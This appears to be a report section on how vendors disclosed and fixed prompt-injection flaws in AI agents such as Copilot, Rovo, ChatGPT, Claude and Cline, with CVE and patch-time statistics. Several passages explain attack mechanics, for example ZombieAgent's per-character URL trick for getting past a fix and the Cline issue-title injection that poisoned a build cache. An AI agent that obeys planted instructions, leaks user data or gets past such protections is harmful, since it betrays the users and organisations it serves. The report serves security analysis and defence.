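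Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a zero-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not need to act. About four months seems slow for a flaw that Microsoft rated Critical, especially since no customer had to install a fix. The dates do not show whether Microsoft had blocked part of the attack earlier.

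EchoLeak also received a CVE identifier. In the copy of the record kept by GCVE, a public vulnerability database, the affected version is a dash, presumably because Copilot's customers do not choose a version. The identifier gave customers nothing to install, but it created a public record of the flaw, and CISA could have listed the flaw if attackers had started exploiting it.

Atlassian fixed a similar leak in 2026 without a CVE. Its assistant, Rovo, searches a company's Jira tickets, Confluence documents and other connected services. The security firm Varonis found that a link could load an attacker's instructions into Rovo's chat. If a signed-in user clicked the link, Rovo carried out the instructions with that user's privileges and sent the results to the attacker. The Hacker News (2026) describes a demonstration that extracted a private key from Confluence. Atlassian fixed the flaw on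 its servers on 8 July, and the researcher confirmed the fix. The report was rated P2, the second-highest priority, on the bounty platform Bugcrowd and earned $6,000. Varonis named the flaw RovoBlast and published it on 7 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

A US agency that used both products could therefore find EchoLeak in the public record, but would have had to read the security press to learn about RovoBlast. RovoBlast could not have entered the KEV catalog.

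Atlassian's handling of a second Rovo report looks much worse. On 23 May, the security firm PromptArmor reported that hidden instructions in an uploaded file could make Rovo leak data. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads such a file and asks Rovo to organise tickets. Rovo adds the contents of tickets and documents to a web address that the attacker controls, then opens the address. Atlassian assigned a case number two days after the report. PromptArmor followed up on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August, 74 days after its report. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix or tell whether the July change had affected this attack.

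Customers could not easily protect themselves in the meantime. PromptArmor found that the attack still worked with web search switched off, because Rovo could still open web addresses with a separate tool. Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. An administrator can block it for individual apps, but Rovo's chat stays available on a site as long as any other Jira app there has Rovo enabled. *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, a post on the Atlassian Community user forum, answers "No", partly on the grounds that Rovo filters and scans uploaded files, but PromptArmor's demonstration contradicts that answer.

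PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click. The Hacker News disagrees, since the victim has to give Rovo the malicious file. The Hacker News seems right about the published example, but PromptArmor adds that the instructions could also arrive in material the victim would not have to handle, such as a support ticket from outside the company. Under a classification like Microsoft's, the same flaw could be Important or Critical depending on which example the finder demonstrated.

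A server-side fix can also leave the results of an earlier attack in place. In July 2026, Zenity Labs published AgentForger, a flaw in the tool for building ChatGPT's Workspace Agents. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) explains that the tool automatically ran any instruction in a link. One click could therefore create an agent with access to the victim's connected accounts, switch off its approval requests and schedule it to run every hour. The attacker would then control the agent by email. The attack required the victim to be signed in, with access to Workspace Agents and at least one connected service.

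OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June. Blocking the link stops attackers from creating new agents but would not delete any they already created. OpenAI would have to search for those separately, much as US agencies must check for intruders after the most serious flaws.

### Fixes that depend on users updating

Koi Security, a company that studies software extensions, reported a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension that let any website send it instructions. The attack also relied on a flaw in a web page run by another company, Arkose Labs. On 18 January 2026, Koi confirmed that a new version of the extension blocked the attack. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because the Arkose Labs page still put users of older versions at risk.

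Koi reported the problem to Arkose Labs on 3 February, and Arkose Labs fixed its page on 19 February. Users who had not updated were therefore exposed for at least 32 days after the new extension was ready. Reopening the case was the right decision because the second fix protected these users without any action on their part. They might have been protected sooner if Koi or Anthropic had told Arkose Labs at the start.

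Automatic updates shorten this delay but do not always remove it. In June 2025, Anthropic fixed a vulnerability in its Claude Code extension for the programming editor VS Code. According to Datadog Security Labs, the extension updates itself, but the update takes effect only after the user restarts the editor. Some programmers leave an editor open for days and stay exposed until they restart it.

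### Attacks that came back after a fix

Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. Fixing it in Copilot did not protect the other products, and an attacker can sometimes get a similar attack to work on a product that has already been fixed.

On 18 June 2025, the security company Radware reported ShadowLeak, a zero-click attack that made ChatGPT leak data directly from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI told Radware on 3 September that it had fixed the flaw. On 26 September, Radware reported a new version, ZombieAgent.

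eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* explains how the new attack got round OpenAI's protection. ChatGPT now refused to add data to a web address. The attacker instead supplied a set of finished addresses, each standing for one character, and had ChatGPT open them in an order that spelled out the stolen text. ChatGPT never had to change an address.

TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the malicious instructions could arrive in an email or an uploaded file, persist in ChatGPT's memory, or spread to other people through the victim's inbox. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December, and Radware announced it on 8 January 2026. Radware did not say how the fix worked. The news aggregator Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that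 OpenAI restricted which links from emails the agent could open. If so, the second fix was broader, because it depended on where a link came from rather than whether ChatGPT had altered it.

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in at most 77 days and ZombieAgent in 81, so it would have met a 90-day deadline both times. But a customer worried about planted emails that steal data would reasonably see both as one problem, which stayed open in some form for 181 days after the first report. A rule that sets a new deadline for each reported attack route can make a vendor look punctual while the problem remains open.

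Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's coding agent automatically on a software project, for instance when someone submits a change. Elad Meged of Novee Security reported several ways to make it reveal secrets. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged said that Anthropic patched and paid for each one, and that each patch revealed where to look next. By the last round, Meged was recovering secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had closed.

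Meged objects to the vendor paying for each bypass separately, because this suggests that it regards the matter as closed when the underlying exposure remains, but does not consider the patches careless. Meged prefers Google's approach to a related report about its command-line agent, Gemini CLI. Google scored the vulnerability 10.0 and called its advisory an "Update to the Trust Model". With that title, Google acknowledged a structural problem, but the title is weak evidence of a broader repair. Meged showed that Gemini CLI did not enforce a restriction the operator had set, which sounds like an ordinary bug.

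Which part of an attack the vendor fixes also matters. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) disclosed a chain of three flaws in Claude.ai on 18 March 2026. The finders call it Claudy Day (spelled "Cloudy Day" in some press reports). TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* lists the parts: invisible instructions in a prompt, a way to send data out, and an open redirect, which is a link on a trusted site that forwards visitors elsewhere. The redirect let the attacker reach victims through a legitimate-looking Google advertisement. The attack worked in an ordinary Claude session without any connected tools and stole data from the user's earlier conversations.

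Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* reports that when the findings were published, Anthropic had fixed the prompt injection and was still working on the other two flaws. That fix was enough to break this attack chain, but the entry point is probably the easiest part for an attacker to replace. Closing the outgoing channel would also have stopped other injections that relied on it. The number of flaws fixed is therefore a poor measure of how well users were protected against the published attack or the next one.

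### Broader fixes at OpenAI in 2026

Two of OpenAI's responses in the autumn of 2026 removed something that an attack needed, whatever the wording of the injected instructions.

The first concerned the isolated containers in which ChatGPT runs code. Containers from different accounts could not contact each other, but they all had access to the same internal service for installing software. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that one container could leave text on that service and another could read it. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how they used this to pass instructions to a victim's ChatGPT and collect email from the victim's connected Gmail account. The victim first had to open a prompt or shared conversation from the attacker. OpenAI retired the internal service, which closed that channel no matter how the instructions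 were worded.

The second was the bypass of Lockdown Mode, the setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing connections. ChatGPT can display web page previews, which it normally keeps isolated. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that Check Point found a way for a preview to open a pop-up window without that isolation. In the desktop application, the window could open without a click. A malicious GPT, which is a customised, shared version of ChatGPT, could send the user's messages to an attacker during the conversation.

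On 18 September, OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed the permissions that made this possible. Check Point retested the method and found it no longer worked, according to *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom. The findings came out on 5 November.

Lockdown Mode takes a better approach than the ShadowLeak fix of a year earlier, which stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses and which Radware got around within weeks. Lockdown Mode's limits apply even if the model has obeyed an attacker. They still failed, but the cause was a window permission, which engineers could remove and a researcher could check. Enforcing the boundary in ordinary software does not prevent bugs, but it means that some attacks depend on bugs that engineers can fix.

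Lockdown Mode is optional, so many ChatGPT users do not have its protection. About a week before Check Point published its findings, Parameter Labs described a separate flaw in the page preview that allowed a shared conversation to take over the account of anyone who opened it and clicked the preview once. A vendor that removes one unsafe permission from a component should probably review the whole component before closing the case.

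### The dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions

Anthropic accepted one report about its desktop extensions and rejected another, although both attacks could let a stranger run commands on the user's computer.

Koi Security submitted the accepted report on 3 July 2025. It covered Anthropic's own extensions for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, which had more than 350,000 downloads in total. The extensions inserted text into system commands without checking it. If Claude read a malicious web page while answering a question, the page could get it to pass on a web address that contained a command. Anthropic confirmed a CVSS score of 8.9, released partial fixes over the summer and completed them on 28 August, 56 days after the report. Koi verified the fixes in September and published in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

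Anthropic fixed the bug by making the extensions handle the text properly. The extensions still ran without isolation and with the user's full access, which made LayerX's calendar attack of February 2026 possible. That attack went through an extension designed to run commands. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* argues that calendar data should not reach such an extension until the user has knowingly agreed at least once. It counted 50 affected extensions.

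Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic replied that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". The company described the extensions as local development tools that users choose, configure and run in their own environment. A spokesperson added that a victim must have deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without asking permission. Anthropic advises users to be as careful with them as with any third-party software.

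This argument has some merit, because the user creates the dangerous combination and Anthropic cannot test every set of extensions that people might install. In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Roy Ben Alta, head of the AI company Oakie.ai, said that chaining actions is the purpose of an autonomous agent and that companies should control which extensions their staff use. Steven Eric Fisher, a security adviser, pointed out that the industry has no common standard for such permissions, so any fix by one vendor would be improvised.

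The case against Anthropic seems stronger, though. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, noted that Anthropic had already built isolation for Claude Code and then released the desktop extensions without it. LayerX's Roy Paz tested three competing agents and found that they asked for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instructions. LayerX sells browser security, so it has an interest in alarming results, but Anthropic confirmed much of the report. A user who lets an extension run commands without asking has agreed to trust Claude's judgement, but not to let anyone who can send a calendar invitation choose the commands.

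LayerX's score of 10 out of 10 is harder to defend, because this attack works only if the victim has installed the right extensions and given them the right permissions. Geordie AI, another security company, noted this dependence, gave the attack a CVSS 4.0 base score of 7.7 and called the overall risk medium. A lower score is a reason to allow more time for a fix, but Anthropic had declined to make one.

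The work required may explain part of the difference between the two decisions. Fixing the bug Koi reported took better handling of some text, while Paz estimated that fixing the one LayerX reported would take weeks and a full redesign. But Anthropic could have reduced the risk without a redesign, for example by having Claude always ask the user before running a command after reading outside content. LayerX's report still lists the flaw as unfixed, though vendors sometimes change a product without telling the finder.

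Google has made a similar distinction. In January 2026, the security firm Miggo showed that a calendar invitation could make Gemini copy a user's private meetings into a new event that the attacker could often read, and Google fixed the flaw. That month, XM Cyber reported that someone with minimal permissions in Google's Vertex AI service could take over more powerful accounts there. Google responded that the services were "working as intended", according to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). The Gemini attacker was a stranger, whereas the Vertex AI attacker already had some access granted by the customer. Vendors seem more willing to accept responsibility for a flaw when the customer's settings did not contribute to it.

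### A report closed before the code changed

Anthropic's handling of a report about its Chrome extension is harder to justify than its decision on the desktop extensions, because a fix would have been easy. In April 2026, LayerX found a flaw, which it named ClaudeBleed, that let other browser extensions give Claude for Chrome instructions by running a script on Anthropic's website. In May, Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, which was a considerable improvement because attackers could no longer write the instructions.

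On 21 May, Manifold Security reported that another extension could still start any of those nine tasks by faking a mouse click. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 in the default mode, where the user must approve the task, and 9.6 when the user has turned approvals off. It suggested a one-line fix to make the vulnerable extension ignore clicks generated by a script.

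According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because the problem was already covered by the ClaudeBleed report, which it said was still awaiting a complete fix. However, Anthropic marked the internal report for that fix as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July, Manifold found the vulnerable code unchanged in a version eight releases later, and The Hacker News confirmed this by examining the same version. As of 14 July, The Hacker News had found no patch, CVE or advisory.

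Combining duplicate reports works only if the remaining case stays open until engineers have fixed every attack route assigned to it. Here outsiders could not tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk. The attack does require the victim to have already installed a malicious extension with access to Claude's website, though, so it is less likely than one that arrives by email.

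Anthropic also closed a second report from Manifold, about a setting in the extension's web address that turned off all permission checks. Only the extension itself could use the setting, so nobody could exploit it from outside at the time, which is a reasonable ground for a low priority. But removing the setting would have been an easy precaution, because if a later bug exposed it, the fake click would no longer need the user's approval.

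Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped Manifold's findings with three other attacks that researchers published within about ten days in July, and argued that they shared one flaw. They all carry the risk that an agent with access to someone's accounts may act for the wrong person, but their causes can differ. Manifold's attack worked whichever Claude model the user had selected, because the bug was in the extension's code. AgentForger was also a familiar kind of web bug. Neither vendor could therefore reasonably claim more time on the grounds that prompt injection has no complete fix.

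### Comparing the dates

The table lists the main cases in order of publication. "Unknown" means that the accounts discussed above do not give the information.

| Flaw and finder | Reported | Fixed | Published | Severity, and who assigned it | CVE | Known exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak in Copilot (Aim Labs) | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 9.3, Microsoft | CVE-2025-32711 | None, according to Microsoft |
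| ShadowLeak in ChatGPT (Radware) | 18 June 2025 | By 3 September 2025 | After 3 September 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Three Anthropic desktop extensions (Koi Security) | 3 July 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 5 November 2025 | 8.9, confirmed by Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |
| ZombieAgent in ChatGPT (Radware) | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
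| Calendar attack on Claude Desktop Extensions (LayerX) | Unknown | Anthropic declined | 9 February 2026 | 10.0, LayerX; 7.7, Geordie AI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claudy Day in Claude.ai (Oasis Security) | Unknown | One of three flaws by publication | 18 March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Data leak in ChatGPT (Check Point) | Unknown | 20 February 2026 | March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No evidence of any |
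| AgentForger in ChatGPT (Zenity Labs) | Unknown | By 8 June 2026 | July 2026 | Critical, assigner unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fake clicks in Claude for Chrome (Manifold) | 21 May 2026 | Not by 14 July 2026 | July 2026 | 7.7 or 9.6, Manifold | None found by 14 July | Unknown |
| File attack on Rovo (PromptArmor) | 23 May 2026 | Unconfirmed on 8 August 2026 | 5 August 2026 | Unknown | None found by 8 August | None reported |
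| RovoBlast (Varonis) | Unknown | 8 July 2026 | 7 August 2026 | P2, Bugcrowd record | None found by 8 August | None reported |
| Lockdown Mode bypass in ChatGPT (Check Point) | Unknown | 18 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No mass theft documented |

According to The Hacker News (2026), Check Point found a flaw in ChatGPT in early 2026 that let a single malicious prompt turn an ordinary conversation into a hidden channel for stealing messages and uploaded files.

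Only four rows give dates for both the report and the fix. All four reports date from 2025, and the fixes took between 56 days and about four months. No row with a fix in 2026 gives the report date, so the table cannot show whether vendors have become faster. Manifold and PromptArmor, which both complained of inaction, gave exact dates for their reports. Finders who want to show that a vendor was slow have a reason to publish the date, so slow cases may be easier to measure than quick ones.

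The choice of cases is skewed in other ways. Most of the finders sell security products. PromptArmor's report ends with an advertisement for its monitoring service, and Radware held webinars about both of its attacks. Such companies have a reason to publish dramatic findings about famous products and leave out attacks that failed. This makes the cases a poor guide to how common serious vulnerabilities are, though it does not make the findings false, and vendors fixed most of these flaws. The cases also exclude flaws that vendors found and fixed themselves, and reports that finders dropped after a vendor rejected them.

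A lack of known exploitation in this table offers little reassurance. Microsoft can search its own logs, so its statement about EchoLeak carries some weight, but it also has an interest in the answer. For Rovo, The Hacker News states only that the two finders reported no attacks on real organisations, and they might not have known of any. Attackers are known to have compromised another tool, the coding tool Cline, through its agent.

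A researcher who publishes every report, regardless of how the vendor responds, would provide a fairer sample. Johann Rehberger came close in August 2025 with a long series of posts on attacks against many vendors' agents, each noting how the vendor had responded. Willison wrote in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors had fixed some of the flaws, but in "an alarming number of cases" had missed the 90- or 120-day deadline Rehberger gave them.

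## Measurements across many vulnerabilities

Large datasets are a better guide than individual cases to how long vulnerabilities usually stay open and how quickly attackers act, but nearly all of their entries concern ordinary software. A flaw in an agent appears in these datasets only if someone records it as a product vulnerability, often under a label that does not mention language models.

### More vulnerabilities, similar fix times

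The broadest measurement is *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers at NIST, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland. *SoK* collects 503 statements by labs, software makers, agencies and researchers about how AI would change vulnerability research, and compares the expected changes with about a decade of public records. The data include 304,028 CVE records published since 2018, CISA's KEV catalog, collections of public exploit code, and a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro that passes vulnerability reports to software makers.

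Organisations published 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 published in the same months of 2025. The share with a Critical or High score rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% from July to October 2026. The number of records that software makers issued for their own products grew 2.8-fold, while the number from third parties grew 1.6-fold, which suggests that companies searching their own code have gained the most from AI so far. It is hard to say how much of the increase AI caused, because most records do not name any tool. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder.

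Makers did not take noticeably longer to fix flaws. Among fixed cases in the Zero Day Initiative sample, the median time from a report to a released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. At Chrome, the median for outside reports was 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Chrome took 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports credited an AI system, though these may have been different kinds of bugs.

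The Zero Day Initiative gives makers 120 days to fix a flaw. Lbath and colleagues conclude that makers have kept meeting this deadline, but the medians show only that at least half of the fixed cases met it. The medians exclude flaws that makers never fixed, and they might stay stable simply because makers plan their work around the deadline. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the sample mainly shows that the surge had not slowed work on other reports. That may be changing. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, though the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

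### Reports that nobody fixes

A stable median can hide a growing number of unfixed reports, so Lbath and colleagues also compared how many reports led to a fix in different programmes. These programmes look for flaws in software generally, not specifically in agents.

| Programme | How the reports reach the code's owner | Reports | Share fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service | Built into the owner's workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
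| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| syzbot, an automated tester for Linux | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet, run by Trail of Bits | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW, an AI agent on HackerOne | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

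The figures for Anthropic and Patch the Planet count fixes up to November 2026, so they probably include reports that maintainers had just received. The programmes also differ in the software they target and the severity of their findings. Still, syzbot had a low fix rate before language models were finding bugs, which suggests that outside maintainers struggle with large volumes of reports whoever sends them.

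According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5% of the vulnerability reports that the software project curl received in 2025 were valid, compared with 97% of one set at wolfSSL, which makes encryption software. By October 2026, curl's maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports. Better reports waste less time on false alarms but leave more real flaws to fix. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, blames such backlogs for the closure of curl's bounty programme and of HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty.

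### Whether attackers have become faster

Lbath and colleagues found no sign in the KEV catalog that AI is shortening the time defenders have to react, as CISA has warned it may. Among vulnerabilities that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% of each year's entries were in the catalog by the day the record appeared, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the record in 2026, up from 1 or 2 days in earlier years.

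These results do not contradict CISA's warning. The typical listed attack already followed disclosure within days, so the median delay had little room to fall. AI might instead let attackers exploit more of the flaws they previously ignored, without changing the median. The measurement also includes only records published up to mid-July 2026. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, was released in August. In a demonstration, it developed attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser using only information that was public when each release came out. If criminals have used such models widely since August, this measurement does not include those attacks.

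The date CISA lists a flaw is also not the date of the first attack. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimates that in 2018 and 2019 attackers first exploited a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out. By 2023 the average gap had shrunk to 5 days, and in 2025 it was about minus 7 days, meaning that on average attacks began before a patch existed. Mandiant sells help against such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming figures. Most of the drop came before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so AI cannot explain that part.

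Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the unchanged pace. Defenders may have handled the extra findings without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways the catalogs capture. The data are consistent with both. A short deadline could be justified in either case, because attackers were already moving within days, and twice as many disclosures can mean twice as many emergencies even if each develops at the same speed.

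Secrecy before disclosure may also protect users less than it used to. An older estimate is that someone else rediscovers about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. In October 2026, however, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. One case does not establish a new rate, but it is a reason to doubt that 90 days of secrecy is as safe as it was when vulnerabilities were harder to find.

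### How quickly organisations install fixes

Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* measures how long organisations take to patch flaws in the KEV catalog. The 2026 edition found that organisations fully remediated only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* presents exploiting vulnerabilities as the most common way attackers get in.

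The figures cover more than 13,000 organisations. According to Abbasi (2026) in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the security company Qualys contributed its analysis of more than a billion anonymised remediation records, collected over four editions of the report. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* describes a further contribution of data. Both companies sell products for finding and managing vulnerabilities, so they benefit if customers think their own remediation is falling behind. Most organisations in the sample probably pay for such products, and organisations that don't may well be slower to fix vulnerabilities.

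CISA's deadlines bind only US civilian agencies, so the Verizon figures show how far most organisations are from that pace, not how often agencies miss the deadlines. The 43-day median may also make organisations look faster than they are, because it presumably covers only the flaws they fixed. If they had fully remediated only 26% of the flaws, a median across all of them would not yet exist.

The share of flaws fixed may have dropped from 38% to 26% because organisations had more to patch, not because they made less effort. CyberScoop gives 11 as the earlier median number of KEV flaws that an organisation had to patch, and CIS puts the increase at roughly 50%. By a rough calculation, the typical organisation may have fixed about four flaws in both periods (38% of 11 and 26% of 16 or 17). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted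 vulnerability research. Organisations were therefore already falling behind before disclosures doubled.

### Prompt injection in the CVE list

The label for prompt injection in CVE records is CWE-1427, a Common Weakness Enumeration category that a security researcher proposed in June 2024. An early example is a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software projects, that let an attacker steal the contents of a private issue through prompt injection. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* dates the flaw's record to February 2025.

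The category is small but growing quickly. In May 2026, the tracker page *CWE 1427* listed 7 records. The Common Weakness Enumeration entry had 19 by mid-October and 29 four weeks later. The last two figures come from the same kind of listing, but the first comes from a different tracker, which may have missed some records. By comparison, there were almost 90,000 CVE records of all kinds from the first ten months of 2026.

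The October and November listings together give details of 18 different records. The table counts their main properties, using the CVSS 4.0 score where a record has one and the 3.1 score otherwise. CISA had rated 17 of the 18 for exploitation, automation and technical impact.

| Property | Records |
| --- | --- |
| Critical or High severity | 11 of 18 |
| Known attacks | 0 of 17 |
| Public demonstration of an attack | 5 of 17 |
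| Attack can be automated | 3 of 17 |
| Total technical impact | 10 of 17 |
| Record names a fixed version | 12 of 18 |

Of the 18 records, 61% have Critical or High severity. This is close to the 56% for all software, and the sample is too small to show a real difference. Ten of the 18 affect tools for programmers, such as GitLab, the Eclipse Theia editor and Amazon's Strands toolkit for building agents. None affects ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The list therefore provides much more evidence about agent software that people install than about the best-known hosted agents.

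CISA's directive gives agencies 3 days to address a total-impact flaw in an exposed system, or 14 days if CISA rates the attack as impossible to automate. Eight of the 18 records fall into the 14-day group. One of them concerns Vibe-Trading, whose agent ran commands with the computer's highest privileges without asking for approval. An attacker only had to plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent would process. CISA may have judged that the attacker cannot control when a victim's agent reads the page, but an attacker could easily automate planting the same text on thousands of pages.

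The exploitation ratings can also be too low. CISA recorded no public demonstration for a flaw in Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents, even though the CVE record links to a page labeled as an exploit. The flaw became public on 5 March 2026 but had no CVE record until 18 August, 166 days later. The delay for the Vibe-Trading flaw was 84 days. During these periods, CISA could not have added either flaw to the KEV catalog, and a security team that relied on CVE records would not have known about them.

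### How many agent flaws the category misses

CWE-1427 misses many prompt injection flaws because analysts often choose a label that describes the bug in the surrounding code. For example, if an agent passes text from a web page to a command line, an analyst can reasonably call the flaw command injection. Indirect prompt injection is the most important kind for agents, but the CWE-1427 guidance suggests that a different category may be needed when a prompt includes material from untrusted third parties, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection".

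Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models and found 295 advisories. Of these, 260 concerned packages that implement language-model functions or commonly support them. Two researchers independently read a random sample of 100 and assigned each to one or more OWASP risk categories. They found prompt injection in 18% of the sample, excessive autonomy or permissions in 20%, and supply chain risks in 44%. By contrast, the ten most common weakness types across all 295 advisories were conventional, and code injection was the most common.

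If the 18% holds for all 260 advisories, about 47 involved prompt injection. Given the sample size, the true number is probably between 30 and 70. The tracker that listed 7 records under CWE-1427 in May 2026 covered a longer period and included both commercial and open-source products. CWE-1427 therefore probably contained fewer than a quarter of the prompt injection flaws with public records at the time. This is a rough estimate, since GitHub advisories do not always have CVE identifiers and the tracker may have been incomplete.

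*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly reports that four conventional injection categories accounted for 65.9% of vulnerabilities in which the attack passes through the model. Those labels may still be correct, since they tell a programmer which code to repair. But a security team that searches for CWE-1427 to find its vulnerable agents will miss most of the relevant flaws.

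Neither study can count flaws that makers of hosted agents fix without publishing a record, so the total number of unrecorded flaws is unknown. Of the twelve cases compared earlier, only EchoLeak is known to have a CVE.

### Which findings carry over to agents

Verizon's finding that organisations are slow to install patches probably applies to agent software that they run themselves. Delays may be harder to notice there because a fix can require more than a new version. Amazon, for example, told users of its Strands toolkit to install a new version and replace any passwords and keys the agent could have exposed. A scanner that checks only the version number would count the flaw as fixed even if an attacker still had a working key. The 43-day median does not apply to hosted agents, which customers do not patch.

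Fix times for ordinary software are a reasonable first guess for ordinary bugs in an agent's code. In the four agent cases with dates for both the report and the fix, the fix took between 56 days and about four months. This is similar to the Zero Day Initiative's medians, but four cases are weak evidence. The comparison does not work for instruction confusion, because a fix usually blocks only one route of attack. Even in ordinary software, a study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. The share is probably much higher for prompt injection, so the time to the first fix can greatly understate how long users remain at risk.

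The low fix rate for bulk reports is probably relevant to open-source agent tools, many of which depend on a few outside maintainers. A large company that builds a hosted agent has more engineers and controls its own code, so its position is closer to Chrome's.

The finding that time to attack has stayed stable applies least to LLM agents. The KEV catalog leaves out many hosted agents, so attacks on agents could become faster or more frequent without changing its medians. The absence of known attacks among the 17 rated records is also weak evidence that none occurred, because an email or web page with planted instructions may leave few traces that a victim would recognise. Organisations should still plan for attacks within days of publication, because an attacker who can exploit a flaw by writing an email is unlikely to need longer than one who must first write exploit code.

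## The costs of leaving a vulnerability open, and of closing it

Confirmed attacks on LLM agents are still rare, so the harm caused by a slow response is known in only a few cases. The best-documented case involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. Its developers did nothing about a report of a serious flaw for 39 days, and an attacker exploited the flaw during that time.

### The Cline incident

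Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025, they added an automated workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and responded to new issues. According to Cline's own account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands in it. The workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, so a stranger could write a title that made Claude run the stranger's code.

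That code could not reach Cline's publishing credentials directly. But the workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with another workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could plant altered files in the cache and wait for the nightly workflow to load them, which would expose the credentials. The attacker could then use the same credentials to publish Cline's regular releases.

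The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He received only a ticket number in response, though his post *Clinejection* lists three further attempts: an email to a Cline developer on 8 January, a message to the chief executive on 18 January and another email on 7 February.

By then someone else was already using the flaw. Bargury (2026) reconstructed the attack from public GitHub records in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. On 28 January, an unknown user opened an issue with malicious instructions in its title and closed it about five minutes later. More test issues followed over the next three days. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly workflow failed in an unusual way, which Khan took as a sign of cache tampering.

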